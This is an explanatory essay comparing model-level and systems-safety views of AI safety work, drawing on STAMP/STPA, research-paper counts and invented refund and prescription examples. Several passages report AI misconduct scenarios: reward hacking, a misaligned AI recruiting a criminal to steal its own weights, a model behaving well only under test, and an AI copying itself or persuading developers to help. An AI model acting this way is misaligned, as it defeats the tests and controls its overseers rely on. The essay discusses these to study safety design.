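# Model-level and system-level views in maps of AI safety interventions

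## What maps of AI safety work sort, and what "model" and "system" mean

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the harm artificial intelligence can do. Some people in the field train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Others monitor finished products for abuse, release a product to a few hundred customers before releasing it to everyone, or draft laws that require companies to report incidents. Each of these is an intervention, which here means any step someone takes to reduce risk from AI. A map of AI safety interventions groups them into categories, defines each category, and lists the interventions that belong in it.

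Many maps of AI safety work sort interventions by the part of the technology, or of its surroundings, that they act on. Refusal training goes under "model", staged release under "deployment", and a reporting duty under "governance". These are component-layer maps. Whether this layout is a good one depends on what needs to be safe. People disagree about whether that is the trained network at the centre of an AI product, or the product together with the people and organisations around it.

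### What a map is for

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 interventions, which they call "mitigations", from 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and research organisations had published since 2023. They tried several ways of sorting them: by stage of risk management, by stage in the AI system's life cycle, by who is responsible, by which risk the intervention addresses, and by whether it targets the technology or human behaviour. A combination of life cycle and target fit the most interventions, so they developed it into four categories and 23 subcategories.

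They expect developers to use the map to check what their own organisation lacks. Regulators could use it to turn a vague duty such as "implement appropriate risk controls" into measurable criteria, and auditors could use it to break a large job into smaller ones. Researchers seeking a neglected problem and funders dividing a budget can use a map in much the same way, by looking for categories that contain little work.

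A map's unit matters because someone working through a list of components will think of something to fund or test for each one, but is less likely to think of the connection between two components if it has no entry of its own. This is an inference about how people use lists, and Saeri and colleagues did not measure the effect. There are signs that maps do leave things out, though, since 16 of the 831 interventions fitted none of the subcategories. Most were minor matters of quality assurance or communication, such as "avoiding hype", but they also included "safety culture", because a condition of a whole organisation is hard to turn into a discrete action.

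The 98% fit is also weaker evidence for the map than it seems, because the items came from documents already based on particular ideas of what counts as an intervention. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) starts from the measures that organisations took after real AI incidents, and it had to add four categories and nine subcategories to the same map. Saeri and colleagues also list as a limitation that the map does not evaluate how interventions affect one another.

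### From a model to a firm with targets

Writers on AI often use "model" and "system" interchangeably, which makes the disagreement hard to follow. An imaginary online shop that wants to use a language model to handle refunds can illustrate the difference.

The model is the trained network, including its weights (the numbers set during training), before anyone adds software, tools or people. Given the text of a complaint about a missing parcel, it can produce the text "refund £40", but producing that text doesn't move any money.

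Next, the shop's engineers write a program around the model. The program puts the customer's message and the order record into the prompt, keeps a history of the conversation, sends any refund line to a payment service, and gives the result back to the model. This program is called the scaffold, or harness, and the payment service is a tool. The AI system consists of the model, the scaffold, the tool, and any filters and permissions the shop sets. The same line of text now triggers a £40 refund. If the engineers raise the payment limit from £100 to £10,000, the AI system can do much more damage, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

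The shop then adds a clerk, who sees each proposed refund on a screen and approves or rejects it. The clerk can stop a bad payment that the software would let through, but only if the screen shows what makes it bad. Safety now depends partly on the clerk's attention and the screen's layout.

Finally, the clerk works in a firm that has targets. A manager wants forty decisions an hour, which leaves ninety seconds for each, so the clerk stops opening the order record. The safety engineering paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the general pattern, in which employees can be highly reliable in pursuing an organisation's other goals and compromise safety in the process. One of its examples is NASA, which gave its space shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a space-station launch before the loss of Columbia, while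 management maintained that other goals came before the launch date. The AI system together with its users, operators, organisations and rules is called a sociotechnical system.

### One model, two harnesses

A benchmark result from September 2026 suggests that what an AI system can do depends on its scaffold as well as its model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for that one model on two harnesses, or scaffolds. Its best score was 62.7% on one and 99.9% on the other.

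The harnesses differ in what the model has to hand at each move. With the Standard harness, it can carry forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the history grows too long it compacts it, which roughly means that a summary replaces the full record. The two headline scores also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through before it acts, so a fair comparison goes row by row:

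| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap is about 36 points at the top setting and about 80 at "low". The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper in every row, so extra spending does not explain the gap.

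OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of that model's confusion to the official harness of the time. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells the interface that offers both settings and recommends it in the same post, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra provide similar evidence.

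The model still matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses (TNW admits that its own coverage did too). On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Switching from Sol to Astra on the same harness therefore raises the score by about 55 points, more than the 36 points from switching the harness at maximum effort.

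Puzzle-game scores measure capability, not safety, but they show that what a model can do depends on the harness. In a further setup, where Astra could write and run its own code, ARC Prize treats the result as "the combined performance of the model and its tools". The same caution ought to apply to tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, though puzzle-game scores don't show how large the effect would be there.

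### Losses, hazards and failures

Safety engineers had a vocabulary for this sort of problem long before language models. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as something unacceptable to a system's stakeholders, such as a death, an injury, a wrecked vehicle, a leak of sensitive information or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that, under worst-case conditions, will lead to a loss. At a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the distance to the nearest city and on the wind, which the plant's engineers do not control. An aircraft's flight could also end in a loss, but flight is not a hazard in this sense, because hazards are states that engineers try to prevent and an aircraft is built to fly.

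The definition depends on what "system" means. Leveson and Thomas say a system is an abstraction whose boundary the analyst chooses, and they advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. In the refund shop, an engineer who draws the boundary around the software will treat the clerk's hourly target as a fixed part of the environment, while a manager who draws it around the firm can consider changing the target.

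A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts at a pressure it was supposed to withstand. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accepts that component failures still cause many losses, but she is concerned about the growing number in which the components are "all independently working as designed". The *STPA Primer* makes the same distinction between component failure accidents and component interaction accidents.

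An interaction hazard is a hazard that arises in a system even though every component meets its own specification. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington state, where car ferries connect the islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as happens on a ferry. The devices and the ferries all worked as designed, but the rental cars would not start when the boats reached port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

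The anti-theft rule works well in a car park and goes wrong only in combination with a moving deck. One could object that somebody specified the device badly, and that a bad specification is a component defect like any other. The objection has some merit, since Leveson herself attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, but a test of the car on dry land would not have revealed this error.

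The definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of things going wrong together. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term "normal accidents" for accidents he thought unavoidable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unexpected ways. Perrow concentrated on cases where several failures combine, as Dulac and colleagues note, but an interaction hazard can arise without any failure.

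The refund shop can produce one if the scaffold drops the oldest messages from long conversations, as its specification requires. The model proposes a refund whenever it finds a valid complaint and no earlier refund in the conversation, and the clerk approves whatever matches the written policy. A customer receives a refund, keeps chatting, and then complains that the money has not arrived. By then the scaffold has dropped the record of the refund, so the model proposes a second one. The clerk sees a valid complaint and approves it, and the shop pays twice.

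### Where a hazard arises and where to prevent it

Discussions of such cases often conflate where the hazard arises with where it is best to prevent it. The double refund arises from the interaction between the scaffold, the model and the clerk, and someone who inspected any one of them alone would find nothing wrong. Yet the neatest fix may be a change to a single component. For example, the payment service could refuse to pay out more than the value of the order. The engineers could also make the scaffold keep refund records permanently, show past refunds on the clerk's screen, or train the model to check before it proposes anything.

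A flight simulator at the University of Graz is a hardware example of the same point. Leveson and Thomas report that its rudder pedals often broke, although the same production parts did not break in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Anyone who looked only at the pedals would buy stronger ones or blame the pilots, but the best fix was to change the software, because the damage arose from the way pilot, pedal and software worked together.

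A change to the system can also catch a defect in the model. If the refund model invents an order number, a scaffold that looks up every number before passing a refund on will catch the mistake without any retraining. Dulac and colleagues observe that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a ship sinking.

So work on the model may be the right remedy for an accident that arose from an interaction, even if the model was not at fault. This matters for maps because they sort interventions, and an intervention belongs where the accident is prevented, not where it arose. A map without a heading for interactions might still include everything needed to prevent accidents that arise from them, though its users might not know to look for it there.

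Which fix is best also depends on the goal, since the cheapest fix for one hazard may not prevent the most hazards. Leveson distinguishes the events that directly lead to a loss, such as an explosion, from the conditions behind them, such as a bad valve design, and from systemic factors, such as production pressure or poor feedback from operations. She expects work on the systemic factors to bring the broadest gain, because they contribute to many different accidents. In the shop, that would mean looking at the hourly target as well as the payment service.

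The model-level view is that the trained model is the main thing to make safe, and that safety work should mainly change or test what the model can and will do. The systems-safety view is that safety belongs to the whole arrangement of model, software, tools, people and organisations. Leveson developed this view into an accident model called STAMP and a hazard analysis method called STPA. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes a line from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

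## The model-level view: the trained model as the unit of safety

Many technical researchers start with the trained model when they map their own field. They tend to list the ways a model can turn out badly, and the ways to train, test or contain a better one. Their maps cover the people who use the model and the firms that deploy it only briefly, or mention them only in a sentence about what the map leaves out.

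### Two early maps

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted a list of problems that researchers could start experimenting on straight away. They limited themselves to accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by "where in the process things went wrong", meaning the process of designing and training a machine-learning system. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices:

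- The designer may give it the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (a side effect), or it disables its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess (reward hacking).
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody can review every decision (scalable oversight).
- The objective may be right while the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments with a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or habits it learned in offices prove dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

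The remedies mostly act on the same process. To prevent side effects, a designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward, the score that training tries to maximise. The penalty would grow with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the office's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes made by anyone else. A better penalty would measure the distance from the state the office would be in if the robot had stayed passive, although "passive" is hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box would hardly count.

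The people in this office own the phones, and the robot can occasionally ask them whether they have lost anything. But the map has no heading for the person who operates the robot, or for a building manager who decides which rooms it may enter. One proposal is to make the robot prefer not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. A manager could also prevent this by locking the door. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems with real-world cases to look for aspects that such frameworks do not adequately address.

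In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that used a shorter list, sorting technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They chose these three areas because they cover "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation", as quoted in *new deepmind ai safety research blog*, a notice on the Alignment Forum.

*Safe Machine Learning*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines specification as setting out the system's purpose, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives examples with a robot vacuum cleaner. If it is rewarded for collecting dirt, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. It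 may break a vase because its training included none, which is a robustness problem. Whether people can switch it off easily and safely is a question of assurance.

Assurance partly covers operators, since someone may have to watch the machine and press the switch. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories and says that it does not cover how to train operators or how to integrate AI into existing networks. In 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues published a scheme that adds a category called systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains this as the safety of the larger context in which people deploy the system. Its example is cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse, which is a different kind of problem from a refund clerk having ninety seconds per decision.

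### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's more recent map treats the model's surroundings as a separate level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper considers AI systems that perform at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Severe harm means significant harm to humanity, so a self-driving car crash does not count.

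They distinguish four areas of risk. In misuse, a user instructs the AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, where "knowingly" has a very broad sense. A mistake is harm that the AI system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, in cases where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or controls would not have prevented the harm. The paper deals with misuse and misalignment, and has measures at two levels for each:

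| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Model level | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to get round the refusals; remove dangerous capabilities | Use AI to help people judge the model's outputs during training; train on a wider range of situations |
| System level | Detect and respond to attempts to reach dangerous capabilities; restrict access to vetted users and uses | Treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions, logging, sandboxes and monitoring |

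A few measures fall outside the table. The developer should protect the weights from theft, partly by limiting how many employees can access them alone. Society can also use AI to repair its weak points, for example by patching vulnerable infrastructure quickly.

"System level" here means roughly the AI system, including its filters and permissions. Users appear mainly as possible attackers, and human overseers as people who judge or review what the model does. Shah and colleagues don't claim this is enough. They expect gaps in the training, so they want a second line of defence. They also call governance "equally if not more important" but leave it out of scope.

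The double refund from the imaginary shop would probably count as a mistake, if it were serious enough. Shah and colleagues give the similar case of an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They set mistakes aside because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. Their remedies include staged release and "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect. They may be right about many mistakes, but, as with the rental cars on the ferries, how well testing works depends heavily on which parts the testers combine beforehand.

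The double refund doesn't fit the definition of structural risk either. A single change, such as a payment cap, would have prevented it, whereas structural risks are those that no such change would prevent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can mix their areas, as when a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights. For now they would apply the measures for each area and leave measures specific to combinations to future work.

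### Operators under another heading

A survey of the literature shows that some of the people missing from the model-level view are considered in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. They drew up a separate list of mitigation strategies for each field, and one of the two researchers labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts.

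The safety list has eight categories. Four of them concern the model or its training: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness, reward modelling, and control and capability containment. So does much of "monitoring, detection, and evaluation". "Theoretical foundations" and "forecasting and metascience" are less directly about either. Only "safe deployment engineering", which covers standards, real-world tests and monitoring after release, is mainly about use in the world.

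The ethics list has nine categories, among them "human-computer interaction and factors" and "governance, accountability and compliance". The first includes work on automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, so it covers the refund clerk's difficulty. A researcher who looked only at the safety list could easily miss this work, and few papers would lead her to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers fell into the category they call disengagement.

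The division partly reflects how the papers were collected. The ethics papers come from two conferences where people and institutions are major topics. No conference is devoted solely to AI safety, so the safety papers come from an existing set, extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A different choice of laboratories could have changed the categories.

### Where the papers go

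Counting the papers in each category of safety research gives some idea of how much work goes into it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

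Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much larger sample to ask whether AI safety research addresses racial harm. Language models classified 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, again by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 as safety research. The two sets of categories match only roughly:

| Topic | Delaney and colleagues: company papers | Silva and Oduro: conference papers |
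|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback, including oversight of hard tasks | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 0.9% |
| Making a misaligned model less dangerous ("control") | 0% | 0.1% |

In both samples, most papers study a model, train it or attack it. Almost none study interactions between AI systems, the topic in the table closest to interaction hazards. The samples differ on tests for dangerous capabilities, which are the subject of a ninth of the company papers and almost none of the conference papers, perhaps because companies need these tests to decide what to release. New safety work often appears first in preprints and blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, so a conference count can miss a young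 topic.

Definitions matter just as much. Delaney and colleagues excluded corrections to AI systems already in use, technical work on governance, and work on the contexts in which AI systems operate, so their figures can't show that companies neglect these areas. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety research even when it concerns toy models, but they put the reliability of narrow or deployed models in another class. Both choices make model-level work more prominent in their results. Their least certain label is whether safety was central to a paper. A second language model agreed with that label 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

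The evidence used in the papers shows a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics and 38% analyzed model internals, while 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. The share drawing on deployed systems was higher in ethics papers, but still only 4.8%. Part of the shortage of deployment and audit evidence probably comes from what these conferences publish and how hard the data is to get, rather than from a belief that only the model matters.

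Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked directly at the line between work before and after deployment. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Keywords and a language model picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from companies. The language model then gave each paper one of eight categories:

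- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment and model traits
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering.

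The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and only about 16% of those concern safety at all, so it is not as small as it sounds. The keyword search is also crude. More seriously, Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe a released model's tests and safeguards. A company may employ a large team to run filters and watch for abuse without publishing a paper about it, and Delaney and colleagues point out that some safety work stays unpublished so that attackers cannot learn from it. The counts are decent evidence that published research centres on the model, but they are weak evidence of how companies divide their staff or money, and they don't measure which work prevents more harm.

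### Why start with the model?

Habit and ease of publication may explain some of this pattern, but there are also good arguments for it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, for example, accepts that some of software safety engineering carries over to AI, but argues that it can't be enough because it relies on people having explicitly programmed how the system is controlled. Nobody wrote down the rules the refund model uses to recognise a valid complaint, so someone has to find out what it has learned. This takes methods that study models, although understanding the model isn't enough to make the shop safe.

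One model can serve thousands of deployments, so a fix to the model can reach all of them, while a fix to one shop's payment service helps only that shop. Amodei and colleagues made an early version of this argument about robots. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so they thought it was worth tackling side effects in general, hoping a solution would transfer between tasks. Strauss and colleagues criticise the focus on models, but their work supplies another reason to make the model itself safe. Good behaviour trained into the weights is still present when an outside developer connects to the model through its programming interface, but much of the protection in the company's own chat app may not be. Strauss and colleagues found little or no research on how well such developers replace that protection.

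This argument is strong for outputs that would be bad almost anywhere, such as instructions for a weapon or an invented order number. It is weaker for the double refund. The developer could train the model to look for earlier refunds before proposing one, which would help every shop whose scaffold keeps the record. In the imaginary shop the record is gone, so the better-trained model would look, find nothing and propose the second refund. The fix also covers only one developer's products. Shah and colleagues warn that if other developers do not adopt the same protections, an attacker can switch to a less secure AI system.

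**Unknown uses.** When a developer trains a model, nobody can list everything people will later do with it. The office robot's designers could penalise it for breaking a vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify every disruption in advance. So it makes sense to give the model dispositions that still work in unfamiliar settings. Shah and colleagues pursue this through what they call robust training, which means finding situations where the model fails and adding them to its training.

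The argument works for behavior that a developer can describe without knowing the setting, such as asking before an irreversible step. But sometimes the right action depends on a local fact, such as whether a customer has already been paid. Training can teach the model to ask for that fact but can't supply it. If the developer doesn't know how the model will be used, someone who does has to do part of the safety work. People also disagree about whether anyone can call a model safe without naming a use.

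**Open weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply. Only what is in the weights can then hinder a user who wants to do harm, so the model seems to be the only place where protection lasts.

This is a good argument against relying on outside safeguards for open models, but it supports training less than it first appears to. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, so refusal training may not last much longer than a filter. Safety would last longer if the model never had the dangerous capability or lost it for good. Shah and colleagues say that removing capabilities has "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage useful abilities too. The other reliable option is for an organisation to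 decide to keep a dangerous model's weights private. These points all concern misuse. An honest shop that downloads open weights will still build its own scaffold and hire its own clerk, and it can still pay twice by mistake.

A developer can test a model before release, when the thousands of deployments that will use it do not exist yet. Google DeepMind's researchers use this opportunity to set a threshold at which a capability could enable severe harm, build tasks that stand in for that capability, and measure the model against them. If the model falls below the threshold, they can make an "inability case", a structured argument that the AI system could not cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. If it reaches the threshold, they add safeguards and ask a red team to break them. They may give the team full knowledge of the safeguards, or deliberately weaken them, to make up for the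 greater effort a real attacker might make.

An inability case is attractive because it covers many deployments at once. If a model cannot help to design a weapon with any scaffold, it hardly matters which scaffold a customer builds. But this is difficult to show for every scaffold because, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest, a poor result with one scaffold is weak evidence about a better one. Shah and colleagues also expect that inability cases may stop applying soon, as models improve. And many interaction hazards need no dangerous capability. The refund model only has to read a complaint and write "refund £40", which every customer of such a model wants it to do.

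*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) raises a deeper objection, that a finished AI's behaviour in testing is not a reliable guide to its behaviour after deployment. In one of its examples, a researcher running a simulation of evolution measured each mutant in a separate test environment to remove organisms that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stopped reproducing while it lasted. This happened through simple selection, without any plan, but a model that behaved well only under test would defeat a release test in the same way. It could also defeat a test of the whole AI system, so the objection does not favour either view.

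Korzekwa also argues that advanced AI could do serious damage during development and testing, before any product exists. Policies modelled on product safety, by contrast, assume that most harm comes after deployment, as a faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road. An AI under development might use internet access to copy itself, break into important systems or manipulate people, and even without access it might exploit a weakness in the hardware or persuade a developer to help. If Korzekwa is right, safety work that waits for a product, with its customers and operating procedures, will start too late.

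Korzekwa argues convincingly that safety work should start earlier, in the developer's own laboratory. But a model can cause harm during development only if it is running, with some software around it and a route to the outside world. How many such routes exist depends on the network, the sandbox and the staff. Training a model that does not seek influence would reduce the danger, and so would closing the routes. Even at this stage, there is already an AI system to make safe, with people and procedures around it.

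## The systems-safety view: STAMP, STPA and a worked example

Systems-safety researchers first ask which outcomes the whole system has to avoid, and only then what each part, including the model, must do to prevent them. Much of their vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT whose examples mostly involve aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. She proposed her accident model, STAMP, in the early 2000s, and the hazard analysis method STPA is based on it.

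### Safety as a control problem

Older safety engineering methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and overloads the next until somebody gets hurt. Engineers using these methods strengthen parts, add spares, or put barriers between failures. Leveson keeps all these measures, but they do little about software, which doesn't wear out and usually causes trouble by doing exactly what its developers intended.

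STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact and that no part has on its own. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, however good the aircraft and pilots were. The distance between two aircraft isn't a property of either one, so air traffic control has to manage it for the airspace as a whole.

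In STAMP, a constraint is a condition that the system's behaviour must satisfy, such as keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart or never letting the pressure in a reactor exceed a certain value. A loss occurs when the system's parts interact in a way that violates a constraint and its controls are too weak to prevent it. A control is anything that helps to enforce a constraint, such as a relief valve, a checklist, a law, or a workplace culture in which people report problems. A broken part can violate a constraint, so the older chain-of-failures model is a special case of STAMP.

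Leveson also assesses risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, instead of combining the probability of each failure with its severity. Probabilities suit parts that wear out at random, but she and Thomas argue that software and people don't behave that way. However, her approach doesn't give the analyst a single number for comparing two designs or deciding when a risk is small enough to accept.

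### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop between a controller and the process it controls. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It takes control actions, such as opening a valve, and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its actions using a process model, which represents the current state of the process. A person's process model consists of beliefs, while a program's may be a few stored values.

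Many accidents happen because the process model doesn't match reality. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but it wasn't in the software requirements, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered the noise as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

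The lander's program needed a way to tell an unfolding leg from a landing, and someone could spot that need only by considering the legs, the sensors and the program's schedule together. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, because better-made sensors would have passed on the same noise and a backup computer with the same program would have shut down the engines at the same moment.

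A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a false assumption in the design. It can also become wrong later, when feedback is missing, late or misleading, or when the controller misinterprets it. Leveson and Thomas add that a controller may wrongly assume its last command worked. For example, software that has sent a brake command may not send another, even though the aircraft hasn't begun to slow down.

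Most systems contain many control loops, one above another. Air traffic control gives instructions to the pilots, the pilots control the aircraft's automation, and the automation controls the brakes. The control structure is a diagram of this hierarchy in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Analysts don't assume that the commands are obeyed or that the feedback is accurate, because the analysis is meant to find out what happens when either assumption is wrong.

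Managers and regulators are controllers too. Leveson connects the control loop to three ideas from management: responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the actions it can take, and accountability depends partly on feedback. The manager of the imaginary refund shop has the authority to set an hourly target. If her only feedback is the number of decisions, she can't tell that her target is causing bad payments.

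### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson uses the accident to show how the control view differs from a search for failures. The plant had stopped briefly for staff to replace the catalyst pellets in the reactor, and operators were restarting it. The procedure included warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone involved believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, producing gas that raised the pressure.

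Gas could normally escape to the flare, the plant's exhaust system. Liquid must not enter the flare, so an automatic protection system closed the route if the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. During the start-up the liquid rose too high, and the system closed the route. This kept the liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but it also trapped the gas. The operators went on heating the reactor, more gas formed, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

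None of the physical safeguards failed until the vessels themselves gave way. The plant had to satisfy two constraints, one on liquid in the flare and one on pressure in the reactor. The device that enforced the liquid constraint removed a way to enforce the pressure constraint. A more reliable version of the device would still have trapped the gas.

The operators' process model helps explain why they increased the heat when it was already too high and didn't use the manual trip switches, choices that make them look responsible in hindsight. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and nothing showed the operators how fast the temperature was rising. They also had no training in starting up the plant, and they regarded alarms and pressure swings as normal during a start-up. The control software was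 little help because its designers had configured it for normal operation.

The mistaken belief about the catalyst came from earlier tests showing that it did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. The new composition had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, but no explosions. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper, and made a few spot checks of whether staff used them.

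If people and organisations count as components, Moerdijk was not a pure interaction hazard. Shell didn't follow its own procedures for managing change, and it staffed the start-up with operators who lacked the qualifications stated in the refinery's safety report. Both were departures from specification, so the claim that everything worked as designed is true only of the physical safeguards. Even so, an inspector who tested the shut-off to the flare in isolation would have passed it.

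CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies STAMP to past accidents by examining why each controller in the structure acted as it did. Leveson used it to analyze the Moerdijk accident, working from the Dutch Safety Board's report, which did not explain some of the managers' reasons.

### STPA on an invented prescription service

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same ideas before an accident. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could produce them. Engineers can start before a detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap. Companies in aviation, defence and car-making use it widely, and there is some evidence that it finds hazards older methods miss.

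This example and its numbers are invented. A medical practice receives 500 requests a day for repeat prescriptions. An AI agent, made up of a language model and its scaffold, reads each patient's record and drafts a prescription with a short summary of the reasons. The draft then waits in a queue, often for several hours, until a pharmacist approves it.

**Losses and hazards.** The practice wants to avoid two losses: a medicine harms a patient (L1), or a patient comes to harm through going without a medicine (L2). Two hazards could lead to them:

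- H1: A patient has an approved prescription for a medicine that the current record rules out (L1).
- H2: A patient runs out of a medicine that he or she still needs (L2).

Neither hazard mentions the model, the pharmacist or the software. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because an analyst who names a component at the start can easily overlook other causes. "The model misreads the record" would be a poor hazard because it is only one possible cause of H1. A team that began with it would probably spend most of its time on the model. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. For H1, the constraint is that no patient may have an approved prescription for a medicine that the current record rules out.

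The practice manager, at the top of the control structure, sets the pharmacist's procedures and workload and sees a daily count of approvals. The pharmacist can approve a draft, reject it, or place a hold, which blocks repeats of a medicine for one patient while it lasts. The feedback she receives is the draft and its summary. The agent, below her, can submit a draft or refer the request to a doctor, and it gets its feedback from the patient's record. All three are trying to control the patient's supply of medicine, which is the process at the bottom of the structure.

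Doctors, hospitals and laboratories also add information to the record. The pharmacist can open the full record, and must do so under her procedure if anything in the summary looks odd. But when the record changes, nothing updates a draft that is already waiting or alerts the pharmacist to the change. Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose this kind of flaw.

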